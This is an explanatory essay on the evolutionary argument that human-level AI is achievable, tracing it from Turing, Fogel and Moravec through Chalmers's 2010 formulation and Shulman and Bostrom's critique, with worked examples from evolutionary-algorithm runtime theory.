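# The evolutionary argument that human-level AI is achievable

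## What the argument claims

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI) is an inference from biology to engineering. Natural selection has no foresight, and it produced human intelligence. Engineers do have foresight, and they have computers as well, so they should be able to produce intelligence of the same level in a machine. In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

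1. Natural selection produced human-level intelligence.
2. If natural selection could produce it, human engineers can produce it too.
3. Therefore human engineers can produce human-level AI.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known formal statement in *The Singularity* (2010). He used it to support the claim that human-level AI will arrive "before long", which in that paper means within centuries. This claim was the first step in a longer case that such machines would go on to design machines far more intelligent than any person. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the evolutionary argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), where they wrote that its proponents want to show that human-level AI is "not just possible but feasible within this century". The conclusion is about whether people can build human-level AI, not whether they will choose to. Chalmers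 set aside wars, bans and lack of interest as "defeaters" that could stop a project otherwise within reach.

"Human-level" has two meanings in this literature. Chalmers meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he measured intelligence only by behaviour, so a machine could qualify whether or not it was conscious. Shulman and Bostrom used a stricter definition, a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The average adult cannot design a bridge or prove a hard theorem, so a machine might well meet Chalmers's definition but not theirs. Neither definition requires a machine to be equally capable in every field. Shulman and Bostrom thought a uniformly human-level machine was unlikely, except perhaps as a close copy of a brain, because software already outperformed people in many fields.

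### Natural selection as a blind search

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences. Darwin's example was a population of wolves in which some have longer legs. Those wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs. Many of the cubs have long legs too, so long legs spread over the generations.

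According to *The Components of Natural Selection*, part of an evolution textbook from W. W. Norton, natural selection is inevitable once there is variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Philosophers have found problem cases, such as populations that meet Lewontin's conditions yet stay the same because selection holds several variants in balance. These cases don't undermine the evolutionary argument, which requires only that many rounds of selection can sometimes build a complicated organ. Darwin supported that claim with the example of the eye, which could begin as a light-sensitive patch and improve by small steps, each useful to its owner.

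In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins called natural selection blind because it does not see ahead, does not plan and has no purpose. Stevan Harnad (1997), in *Re: "The Blind Watchmaker"*, an online exchange about the book, added that nobody has to do the selecting, because success just means leaving more offspring. A blind search is therefore a search by variation and selection, with no foresight and no representation of the goal. Such a search produced human intelligence without aiming at it.

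### The same search on a computer

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that starts with a set of candidate solutions, often random ones, makes altered copies, scores them and keeps the better ones for the next round. An engineer writes the scoring rule, which is called the fitness function. In nature, the environment determines the score, which is the number of surviving offspring.

The simplest example is a program that evolves a string of ones and zeros, or bits. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) describes one that keeps a single string at a time. It copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, where n is the string's length, and the copy replaces the original unless its score is lower. In a test problem called OneMax, the score is the number of ones. If the string is 01001010, which scores 3, and the copy is 01011010, which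 scores 4, the copy replaces it. If the next copy is 00011010, which scores 3, the program discards it. The program eventually reaches 11111111 by comparing the scores of copies and originals, without ever containing a description of that string.

To estimate how long this takes, suppose k zeros remain. The chance that a copy flips exactly one of them and no other bit is (k/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least k/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most e·n/k tries. Adding up the waits as k falls from n to 1 gives a total of roughly e·n·ln n. In *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018) quote a sharper formula, which gives about 1,070 tries for 100 bits, although there are about 10^30 strings of that length. They also ran the program 100 times on 500-bit strings, and it needed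 7,569 tries on average, compared with about 7,510 by the formula.

The problem called Needle changes only the fitness function. The string of all ones scores 1 and every other string scores 0, so a string with 99 ones scores the same as a string with none, and the program wanders until it hits the target by accident. Benjamin Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, cites the expected number of tries as about 1.58 × 2^n, which is slightly worse than guessing at random. For 100 bits, that is 2 × 10^30 tries, about 10^27 times as many as in OneMax. Adding a 101st bit adds about thirteen tries in OneMax but doubles the number in Needle. If the score rises as the string moves away from the target, the expected number of tries can be higher still, growing as n^n, or around 10^200 for 100 bits.

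The power of a blind search depends heavily on whether small improvements lead towards the goal. Researchers describe this as a fitness landscape, with slopes where small changes bring improvement and plains where they make no difference. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that nobody knows how well the landscape around intelligent systems suits this kind of search. Toy problems cannot settle that, but they do show that a blind process may succeed because the problem was easy, because it had an enormous number of tries, or because it was lucky.

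### What a search costs

The total computation depends on both the number of candidates tried and the computation needed to score each one. *Beyond Speedups* (2026), a study of evolutionary algorithms on graphics processors, notes that scoring is often the part that takes the most computation. A bit string can be scored by adding up its digits, but Shulman and Bostrom thought that scoring a candidate mind would plausibly mean simulating how a brain develops, learns and thinks.

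Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s is the rate, in operations per second, which older papers often write as FLOPS. Japan's K computer, the most powerful in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Even if each try in the 100-bit Needle problem took only one operation, that machine would need more than six million years.

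Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain vary widely with the level of detail. A honeybee has just under a million neurons. Simulating its brain in real time takes about 10^9 FLOP/s with the very simple neuron model that Shulman and Bostrom cite, which needs about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. It takes about 10^12 FLOP/s with an electrically realistic model, which needs 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. The two estimates differ by three orders of magnitude, which is a modest difference for this subject.

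### Possible, findable, soon

People who cite evolution as evidence about AI often run three claims together.

One claim is that a physical system can be intelligent. The human brain is enough to show this if it is entirely physical, which Chalmers thought the evidence favoured but did not entirely settle. The brain's history is irrelevant to this claim, because a brain formed by a freak accident would prove it just as well.

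Another claim is that a search without foresight can find a system with human-level intelligence. The existence of brains does not establish this, because some things are easy to specify but hard to find. In the Needle problem, for example, anyone can write down the target string of a hundred ones, but blind search has no realistic prospect of finding it. Evolution is a case where the search succeeded, since variation and selection produced human intelligence on at least one planet over about four billion years. This success is evidence about how easily intelligence can be found, which a bare appeal to the brain does not provide. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same search would fail elsewhere, which cannot be determined from one success.

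Another claim is that people will soon find a way to build human-level AI. The brain and its evolutionary history are not enough to support this claim, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years for its search, and a laboratory has neither. Predicting a date therefore requires a further assumption, either about how much better engineers are at searching than natural selection, or about how fast computing power grows. "Soon" can mean anything from this century to the several centuries that Chalmers allowed.

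A person can accept part of the argument without accepting the rest. Someone who thinks human intelligence was a fluke has less reason to expect engineers to find the design, but still no reason to doubt that thinking machines are possible. Someone who grants that evolution's blind search would produce intelligence on most planets with life may still think engineers are a thousand years from matching it.

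### Why copying a brain is a different argument

Chalmers gave another argument for human-level AI alongside the evolutionary one. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour), and that an emulated brain would be an AI. The evidence for this argument is the brain itself, regardless of how it came about.

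If only one living planet in a trillion trillion ever produces intelligence, the evolutionary argument loses most of its force, because the success on Earth would then be a matter of luck and little evidence of how hard the problem is for engineers. The emulation argument would be unaffected, since there are brains here to copy. If the fine structure of the brain is too intricate to record, emulation would fail, but the evolutionary argument would survive because it requires only that some intelligent design can be found, which need not be ours. Both arguments are threatened if something nonphysical steers the brain in a way that no machine can reproduce, because copying the brain or repeating the evolutionary search might not then produce a human-level machine.

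The evolutionary argument also leaves the method open. Chalmers listed four possible routes to AI: emulation, artificial evolution, writing the program directly, and machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from exposure to a suitable environment. Evolution's success is meant to raise confidence that some route will work, and engineers need not imitate it. But Chalmers was mainly interested in machines beyond the human level, and for these the choice of route matters. Making a brain emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent, he observed, whereas people could probably improve an evolutionary algorithm that had reached human level and run it further. This gave him a reason not to rely only on emulation.

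### The premises in dispute

Shulman and Bostrom took it as well established that evolution produced human intelligence. The dispute is over whether it follows that engineers can produce it too, an inference they set out in two versions. In the problem-difficulty version, evolution's success shows that building intelligence is not extremely hard, whatever the method. In the evolutionary-algorithm version, computers will be able to rerun a comparable process of selection.

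Both versions rest on the non-hardness premise, that evolving human intelligence did not need extraordinary luck. The problem-difficulty version adds the engineering premise, that what was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. The evolutionary-algorithm version instead adds the compute premise, that computers will soon match the relevant search done by natural selection.

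## 1950 to 1978: Turing, Moravec and the first objections

### Turing's child machine

The engineering premise predates the evolutionary argument. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether a digital computer could hold a typed conversation so well that a questioner would often mistake it for a person. He thought the machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty programmers working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day could fill that storage in fifty years if they discarded nothing, and he wanted a faster method.

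Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Nobody would design a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection.

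Turing hoped that the experimenter would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, whereas an intelligent experimenter can look at a machine and judge it. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

Turing also noted that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives little information, no more in total than the number of rewards and punishments given. Learning a poem that way would be like playing Twenty Questions with a blow for every "no". He therefore wanted a second channel of communication, such as orders in a symbolic language. Natural selection has no such channel, because an organism's success is reflected only in its descendants.

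Even so, he advised building some randomness into the machine. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. A search that tries the possibilities in order may have to cross an enormous stretch with no solution. Random sampling avoids this if satisfactory behaviours are plentiful, which Turing thought probable but did not show. Randomness would not have helped in a problem like Needle, where only one string scores anything. Turing had already listed a "genetical or evolutionary search", with survival value as its criterion, in a 1948 report that was published only after his death.

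Turing used evolution as a model for a method of building thinking machines. He did not argue that machines can think because evolution produced thinkers, and he told readers that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He taught a child machine a few things, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

### Breeding machines that predict

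Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1966), in *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, tried to produce AI by running a small evolutionary process on a computer. They defined intelligent behaviour as the ability to predict one's environment and to turn each prediction into a response that suits some objective. In their experiments, the environment was a string of symbols and the candidates were finite-state machines. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states, and each symbol it reads, together with its current state, determines which symbol it emits and which state it enters next. Each machine had to predict the next symbol in the string.

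In the basic experiment, the program kept three machines and made one altered copy of each by adding or deleting a state, redirecting a link between states, or changing the starting state. It scored all six on how well they predicted the symbols seen so far and kept the best three. One run found perfect predictors of the endlessly repeating pattern 101110011101 after 19 symbols. The machines had between eight and ten states after several thousand generations. In another test, the evolving population predicted better than people who could see the last ten symbols.

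A test with prime numbers showed how much the scoring rule mattered. The machines had to predict a string with a 1 at each prime position and a 0 everywhere else. They came to score well with very few states, because primes become rarer as numbers grow and a machine can usually be right by answering 0. The computer did the searching, but people had to notice that this score rewarded the wrong thing. Fogel, Owens and Walsh then gave extra credit for predicting a rare symbol, and the machines began to treat multiples of 2 and 3 as non-primes, with hints of the same for multiples of 5.

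In the last and less successful test, the experimenters made sixteen signals in four groups of similar shape, evolved a machine on each signal, and checked whether it also predicted the others in its group. Each machine did well on its own signal, but none sorted the signals as a person would. The experiments showed that variation and selection can build a small predictor when partial success earns a partial score, but a machine with ten states is too simple to be much evidence about human-level AI.

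### The argument run backwards

In April 1966 the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia held a two-day symposium at which mathematicians and physicists put their doubts about evolutionary theory to biologists. *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (Moorhead and Kaplan, 1967) contains the papers and the disputes that followed them. Two of the skeptics, Marcel-Paul Schützenberger of the University of Paris and Murray Eden, an electrical engineer at MIT, used computers as evidence.

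Schützenberger argued that blind search fails on computer programs and so cannot be the whole explanation of living things. The evolutionary argument is an inference in the opposite direction, from nature to machines.

Schützenberger treated a genome as a text and mutations as typing errors by someone who doesn't know the language. Selection acts on the organism's physical body, so it can improve the text only if small changes to the text fairly often produce small, workable changes in the body. He could find no principle in biology that explained why they should. Small changes to computer programs did not have this effect. If someone altered letters or blocks of a program at random, he said, the chance of even seeing what the new program would compute was below 1 in 10^1000, because "it just jams". A jammed program has no output for selection to act on. He gave no calculation for the 1 in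 10^1000 figure.

He also rejected the idea that evolution's long history made it impossible to compare with computers. A species that breeds once a year has a million generations in a million years, and a computer of the 1960s could repeat a short program at least that many times in ten days. He was using an early form of the compute premise to argue against evolution, though he counted only generations and left out population size and the computation needed to test each member.

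Eden based his argument on the number of possible proteins evolution had to search. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20^250, or about 10^325, possible chains of 250 links. Using deliberately generous assumptions, he estimated that no more than about 10^52 protein molecules had ever existed on Earth. He concluded that either useful proteins are very common or strong regularities lead the search towards them. He favoured the second explanation and thought biologists had yet to find the regularities. He added that attempts to make computers learn by random variation and selection had been "spectacularly unsuccessful" even with billions of variants, although he allowed that the programmers might have set up the problem badly.

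The geneticist Sewall Wright replied that selection does not have to visit every possibility. In Twenty Questions, a player can find one object among a million with twenty yes-or-no answers. Five such answers can identify one of 20 amino acids, so 1,250 can identify any chain of 250. Wright admitted that the analogy was imperfect. It assumes that each amino acid can be tested separately, as in OneMax, where every correct bit raises the score. Eden answered that he had never claimed evolution must search the whole space. His point was that long routes through it vastly outnumber short ones, and that nobody had explained why evolution found a short one.

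Eden had calculated that turning one chain of human haemoglobin into another would take at least 120 mutations. Conrad Waddington, an embryologist, objected to the assumption that mutations happen one after another. He replied that a sexually reproducing population carries many variants at once and keeps recombining them, so adding up the waiting times for each mutation gives a wildly wrong answer.

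The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied to Schützenberger that a large proportion of changes to a protein do not make it useless. He cited enzymes that still worked after a single amino acid was replaced, but with slightly different properties, such as a different preferred acidity. "I believe you!" Schützenberger said, but he still wanted to know what general principle made it so. Waddington told him, "We are not interested in your computers!" when Schützenberger said that he wanted to build such programs himself.

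Waddington did offer part of an explanation. Genes are more like instructions for building a body than a drawing of one, and the body develops as cells carry them out. He illustrated this with a string of the letters A, B and C, in which a fixed rule chooses each new letter by comparing two earlier ones. A wrong letter switches the string from one repeating eight-letter pattern to another rather than turning it into gibberish. Schützenberger objected that this was only a finite-state machine, the kind of device that Fogel, Owens and Walsh were evolving, and that such machines are too weak to account for life or even for language.

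Alex Fraser, a geneticist who simulated selection on computers, disputed the claim about machines. His programs represented an organism as a set of genes with plus and minus variants, recombined the genes, and selected among the results. They reached useful answers surprisingly fast. His candidates could always be scored, whereas Schützenberger's altered programs usually produced nothing.

Lewontin's enzymes are a strong answer to the biological objection, because they show that random changes to a genome often leave something that works. The dispute is a bigger problem for the evolutionary-algorithm version of the argument for AI. Engineers who want to evolve a mind need an encoding that tolerates many errors, as the genetic code and the process of development do in living things. The success of DNA shows that such an encoding can exist for bodies and brains, but not how to write one for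 software. The dispute matters much less for the problem-difficulty version, since a programmer can read a broken program and repair it.

At the symposium, Waddington argued that usable proteins must be fairly common, because otherwise life would almost certainly never have found any. Lewontin rejected this inference because the first success may have been a tremendously improbable event, and such events do occur. His objection also applies to the non-hardness premise, which makes the same kind of inference about intelligence.

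### Moravec's animals

In the mid-1970s, Hans Moravec was at Stanford, trying to make a vehicle use a television camera to steer itself around obstacles. His program took several minutes to process each picture. In his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec argued that intelligence is easier to build than people supposed and that researchers were failing mainly because their computers were far too slow.

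Moravec's case begins with a survey of clever animals. Octopuses and squid are molluscs, most of which are slow shellfish, but they have large brains and eyes that form images. These brains and eyes evolved separately from ours, and an octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside. After many failed attempts, it holds the bowl with three tentacles and pulls on the cork with a fourth.

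Most birds outperform all mammals except the higher primates on tests in which the experimenter repeatedly switches the rewarded response, and they rely on brain regions that mammals lack. Crows can recognise up to seven objects without counting, compared with three or four for people. Moravec credited dolphins with problem-solving ability close to our own. Indian working elephants usually learn about 500 commands, and some stuffed their bells with mud before stealing bananas at night.

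This evidence is uneven. Much of it consists of films and anecdotes, and whales and elephants are mammals, so they inherited their basic brain plan from ancestors they share with us. Moravec (1980) returned to the subject in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* and listed three instances of intelligence: the line leading to mammals, the birds, and the octopuses and squid. Their separate histories make it less likely that a capable brain is a fluke, although we would not be here to make the list if our own line had not become intelligent. None of the other animals developed a technological culture, so the survey is much better evidence that fairly clever animals evolved repeatedly than that human intelligence would.

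Moravec then connected biology to engineering with the principle that if a device is so difficult to design that our technology cannot build it, we should not expect to find it in nature either. Conversely, he wrote, if we find something that evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". These two statements are logically equivalent, so the second does not support the first. Moravec supported the principle by arguing that evolution and technology are both searches. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines, with limited time and resources. Technology has the advantage that people can predict how a simple trial will turn out before making it, which he thought was why civilisation develops new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biology.

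Moravec's example was flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aircraft. Early inventors struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, and once engines improved, aircraft surpassed birds within a few decades. He thought that computing power would do for AI what engine power had done for flight. The analogy shows that people have matched evolution at one task, but flight may have been an unusually easy one.

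### Designing in stages

Moravec also explained how any search, natural or human, could reach something as complicated as a brain. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so testing complete designs soon becomes hopeless. A designer can instead perfect small assemblies, combine them into larger ones, and so on. The effort then grows exponentially with the size of each stage, but only in proportion to the number of stages. The overall plan takes additional effort, which grows exponentially with the number of stages.

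He gave the rule in words, but it can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a design consists of 100 two-way choices and only one combination works. Testing complete designs may take 2^100 trials, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If the design divides into ten stages of ten choices, and each stage can be tested by itself, the search needs at most 10 × 2^10, or 10,240, trials. At a million trials a second, the staged search would finish in about a hundredth of a second, while testing complete designs could take around 4 × 10^16 years.

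Planning limits how finely the work can be divided. The table assumes that the plan requires one two-way decision per stage and that these decisions can be tested only together.

| Stages | Choices per stage | Trials for the stages | Trials for the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 4 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| 5 | 20 | 5,242,880 | 32 | 5,242,912 |
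| 10 | 10 | 10,240 | 1,024 | 11,264 |
| 20 | 5 | 640 | 1,048,576 | 1,049,216 |

Dividing a design into stages reduces the search only if a good stage can be recognised before the rest of the design exists. If the only possible test is whether the complete design works, dividing it into ten parts doesn't help, because the ten sets of 2^10 possibilities multiply to 2^100. The best choice in one stage must also not depend much on the choices in the others, and something has to determine where one stage ends and the next begins.

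Evolution meets the first condition only when each intermediate form is useful to the animal that has it, or at least does it little harm, whereas an engineer can test half a machine on a bench. Moravec accepted that designs built in stages use more parts and work less efficiently than the best possible design. He thought evolution had worked in stages, building amino acids into proteins, proteins into cells and cells into organs. If he was right, evolution needed much less luck than Eden's numbers imply. But engineers cannot design a mind in stages until they know what the useful stages are, and they cannot learn that from the fact that brains exist.

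### A million times too slow

Turing had thought computers were already fast enough, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Moravec instead compared whole computers with whole brains, in which billions of slow parts work at the same time. He made his estimate in two ways, both using the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories.

Moravec began with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treated as a picture of a million points. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as a layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation on such a picture, such as finding edges, so he took it to perform about a thousand operations on each picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.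 Moravec then reduced the gap by a factor of ten, because a computer does not need to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

The other estimate is based on how often nerve cells change state. If the nervous system has 40 billion nerve cells, and each can start or stop firing once a millisecond, it can process up to 40 × 10^12 bits a second. Moravec credited the PDP-10 with about 8.5 × 10^6. The ratio is nearly five million, which he rounded to "about a million". Both estimates assume that nerve cells are simple and that the brain uses them efficiently, so their rough agreement is only modest support.

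Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a machine equal to a human brain would cost a million dollars by the late 1980s. Two decades later, Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s. All these figures cover only the computing power needed to run a mind that somebody has already designed. They leave out the trials needed to find the design, so they cannot establish the compute premise.

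### McCarthy's reply

Moravec had circulated an earlier version of the essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, in May 1976. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (McCarthy, 1976). He doubted Moravec's conclusions in general but shared his optimism.

McCarthy's main objection was that the field might lack the necessary ideas. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec had asked for. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if people programmed them well enough, and he rejected Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

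He supported this with Moravec's own figures. If seeing takes about a thousand simple operations per picture, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-quality vision in slow motion.

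This is a good objection to the claim that only computing power was missing, but a weaker one to the claim that more power helps, because speed also determines how many ideas a researcher can test. Moravec complained in the later version of the essay that promising changes to his vision program would have stretched a typical run to days or weeks. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase. Some researchers side with Moravec fifty years later. The blog New Savanna (2026) has an essay by a computer-vision researcher whose carefully designed system lost in 2021 to a simple one trained with far more computing power. The researcher then found the same lesson in Moravec's 1976 essay.

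McCarthy's objection counts against predictions based only on hardware, including Moravec's ten-year forecast. It barely weakens the problem-difficulty version, which allows that what is missing may be an idea. McCarthy was more confident than Moravec about what good design could do with little computing power.

McCarthy also took Moravec to be recommending networks of artificial nerve cells on the grounds that animals have real ones. He called this a fallacy, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", but allowed that he might have misread the passage, which could have been comparing nerves only with hormones. His remark weakens the case for copying the brain, but it helps the evolutionary argument, because it implies that engineers can reach designs that evolution cannot, such as those whose early stages would have killed an animal. McCarthy did not suggest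 that evolution could reach kinds of intelligence that no engineer could design, which would have undermined the argument.

Moravec also observed that evolution had apparently spent most of what he put at two billion years at the lower levels of life, perhaps before sex or cell nuclei had evolved. This makes the engineers' task look smaller, since they start with working computers and don't need to invent the cell. By his chronology, nerve cells are about a billion years old, and mammal brains began growing rapidly only about 100 million years ago. But these short periods don't show that the later steps were easy, because the fossil record would have the same dates if those steps were improbable and happened quickly on Earth by luck.

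## 2010 to 2012: Chalmers's formal version and its critics

In the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University, Chalmers began thinking about machines that design better machines. He later named Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as one likely influence. By the time he wrote his paper, most of the discussion was on internet forums and in popular books, and he wanted academic philosophers to take it up. He therefore set out the reasoning in numbered premises, so that a skeptic would have to deny a specific one.

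The main argument of the paper comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would start an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers divided this reasoning into three premises. There will be human-level AI. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The evolutionary argument supports only the premise that there will be human-level AI, and it shares that job with the emulation argument. In outline it runs:

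1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did this, people can build human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Premise 2 is about what people can do. To reach a conclusion about what will happen, Chalmers assumes that people who can do something and are motivated enough will do it in reasonably favourable circumstances.

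### What the qualifiers allow

Chalmers took "before long" to mean "within centuries", which was cautious by the standards of the subject. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought that allowing centuries made the claim much safer while keeping it near enough to be interesting.

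Defeaters such as war or a ban stop intelligent systems from using their existing capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, and a ban seemed unlikely to them. They thought the American military would not try to stop such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

The phrase "absent defeaters" does not make the conclusion true whatever happens, because not knowing how to build a mind does not count as a defeater. If well-funded researchers worked in peace for five hundred years and failed, the conclusion would be false. Chalmers admitted that the boundary is blurred for shortages of resources, which might count either as defeaters or as a sign that people never had the capacity. If repeating evolution's search took more computing power than the world could ever supply, a defender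 of the evolutionary argument could keep the conclusion by calling this a defeater, but only by setting aside the question in dispute, which is how much computing power the search would need. It is better to count such a shortage as a lack of capacity.

Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour to set aside an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argue that a machine could do everything a person does and still have no mind. Chalmers disagreed with them, but his argument did not depend on who was right, because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

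### His own forecast

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived before about 2040, but he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He was unimpressed by forecasts based on the growth of computing power, because he thought the history of AI showed that software was the bigger bottleneck. He believed nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, which put him nearer to McCarthy than to Moravec.

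Chalmers also took the field's past disappointments seriously. Every method, including artificial evolution, had proved surprisingly difficult, and many of the failed predictions had seemed reasonable at the time. He thought this should lower everyone's confidence, but he still judged that the balance of considerations distinctly favoured human-level AI being achievable.

The view that software is the bottleneck fits the problem-difficulty version of the evolutionary argument better than the evolutionary-algorithm version. In the evolutionary-algorithm version, a computer searches for the algorithm, so enough computing power can make up for a missing idea, and hardware growth is therefore relevant.

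Chalmers's forecast now looks slow. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reports a discussion that January between Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of human-level cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. Amodei expected systems that perform like Nobel laureates in several fields by 2026 or 2027. Either outcome would fit Chalmers's claim about centuries, but would come before 2040, sooner than he expected.

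### Four ways to resist

A critic could deny that evolution produced human intelligence. Chalmers gave more attention to critics who accept that it did but think it used a process that people cannot mechanically replicate. He listed four things that evolution might have needed.

Evolution might have needed help from a superintelligence. In that case, its success would not show what a search without foresight can do. It would still be an example of an intelligent designer making intelligent creatures, though the designer would be far more capable than any human engineer.

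Evolution might have needed some nonmechanical process to produce human intelligence. Chalmers defined a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. A nonphysical mind that acted on the brain might fall outside this definition. He had some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he saw little evidence that anything nonphysical affects behaviour in a way that a machine could not reproduce.

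Chalmers defines a machine broadly. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but these would still be mechanical in Chalmers's sense, and an engineer might learn to exploit them. Chalmers later gave the same answer to Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that human minds exceed the power of any ordinary computer. If they do, and if people are natural systems, then nature contains noncomputational processes that an artificial system could perhaps use too. This answer defends the problem-difficulty version but does little for the evolutionary-algorithm version, which depends on ordinary computers. Later writers who claim that organisms are not computable challenge that version further.

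Although evolution produced intelligence by natural means, the process might have depended on so many particular events, in so many interacting species and environments, that people could never duplicate it or arrange a substitute in a laboratory.

Finally, it might have needed an enormous amount of luck.

### Moving the dispute

Chalmers replied to these objections by replacing "Evolution produced human-level intelligence" in both premises with the claim that evolution produced it "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This made premise 1 stronger and premise 2 weaker, since premise 2 now covers only the case in which evolution had no special help. Objections that evolution did have such help therefore apply to premise 1 rather than premise 2.

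| What evolution needed | Premise denied in the original wording | Premise denied in the revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent help | 2 | 1 |
| Other nonmechanical processes | 2 | 1 |
| A history too complex to duplicate | 2 | 2 |
| Enormous luck | 2 | 1 |

Someone who believes that God guided the evolution of the brain could accept premise 1 as originally worded and reject premise 2, because engineers will have no such guidance. With the revised wording, the same person rejects premise 1 but can agree that people could match an unguided process if there had been one. The disagreement is now explicitly about how evolution worked, as Chalmers wanted.

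The objection from complexity still applies to premise 2. A long, complicated history can be entirely mechanical and free of miracles, so someone who thinks people can never reproduce it will accept the revised premise 1 and still reject premise 2. When Chalmers listed the people who would deny the revised premise 1, he mentioned believers in nonmechanical processes, supernatural intervention and extraordinary luck. He no longer included complexity, and he did not answer that objection until 2012.

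The revision also makes premise 1 less certain. Hardly any scientist doubts that evolution produced human intelligence, but the revised premise adds the claim that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, which is far from established. Chalmers said only that the premise "remains plausible". A reader who accepts the revised premise as ordinary biology has also accepted the non-hardness premise, perhaps without noticing.

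### Is luck a kind of miracle?

In everyday speech, "miracle" can mean a supernatural event or a wildly improbable one, and "nonmiraculously" rules out both. A success of either kind is poor evidence that another attempt will succeed. If a gambler wins a fortune on a single spin of a roulette wheel, the next gambler has no more reason to expect a win than if an angel had stopped the wheel.

The evidence against intervention is stronger than the evidence against luck. Biologists can look for signs of intervention, and what they know about mutation, inheritance and selection gives them good reason to think that none was needed. The same knowledge does not rule out luck. Even if intelligence arises on only one living planet in a trillion trillion, every mutation, birth and death on that planet could still follow the ordinary laws of physics and biology. Extraordinary luck is usually dismissed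 as improbable, but that reason is weak here. As Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet however rarely it evolves.

Luck also comes in degrees, unlike miracles in the supernatural sense. If intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten, its appearance on Earth was slightly lucky and the argument is hardly affected. If it evolves on one in a trillion trillion, the argument is much weaker. The term "nonmiraculous" doesn't specify where between these odds the argument starts to weaken seriously.

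If a nonmechanical process was essential, people may be unable to build a mind at all, but if evolution was merely lucky, they might still work out a design that blind search almost never finds. In that case, both premises could be true as originally worded, but premise 1 would be false as revised, and the revised argument would fail even though its conclusion might be true.

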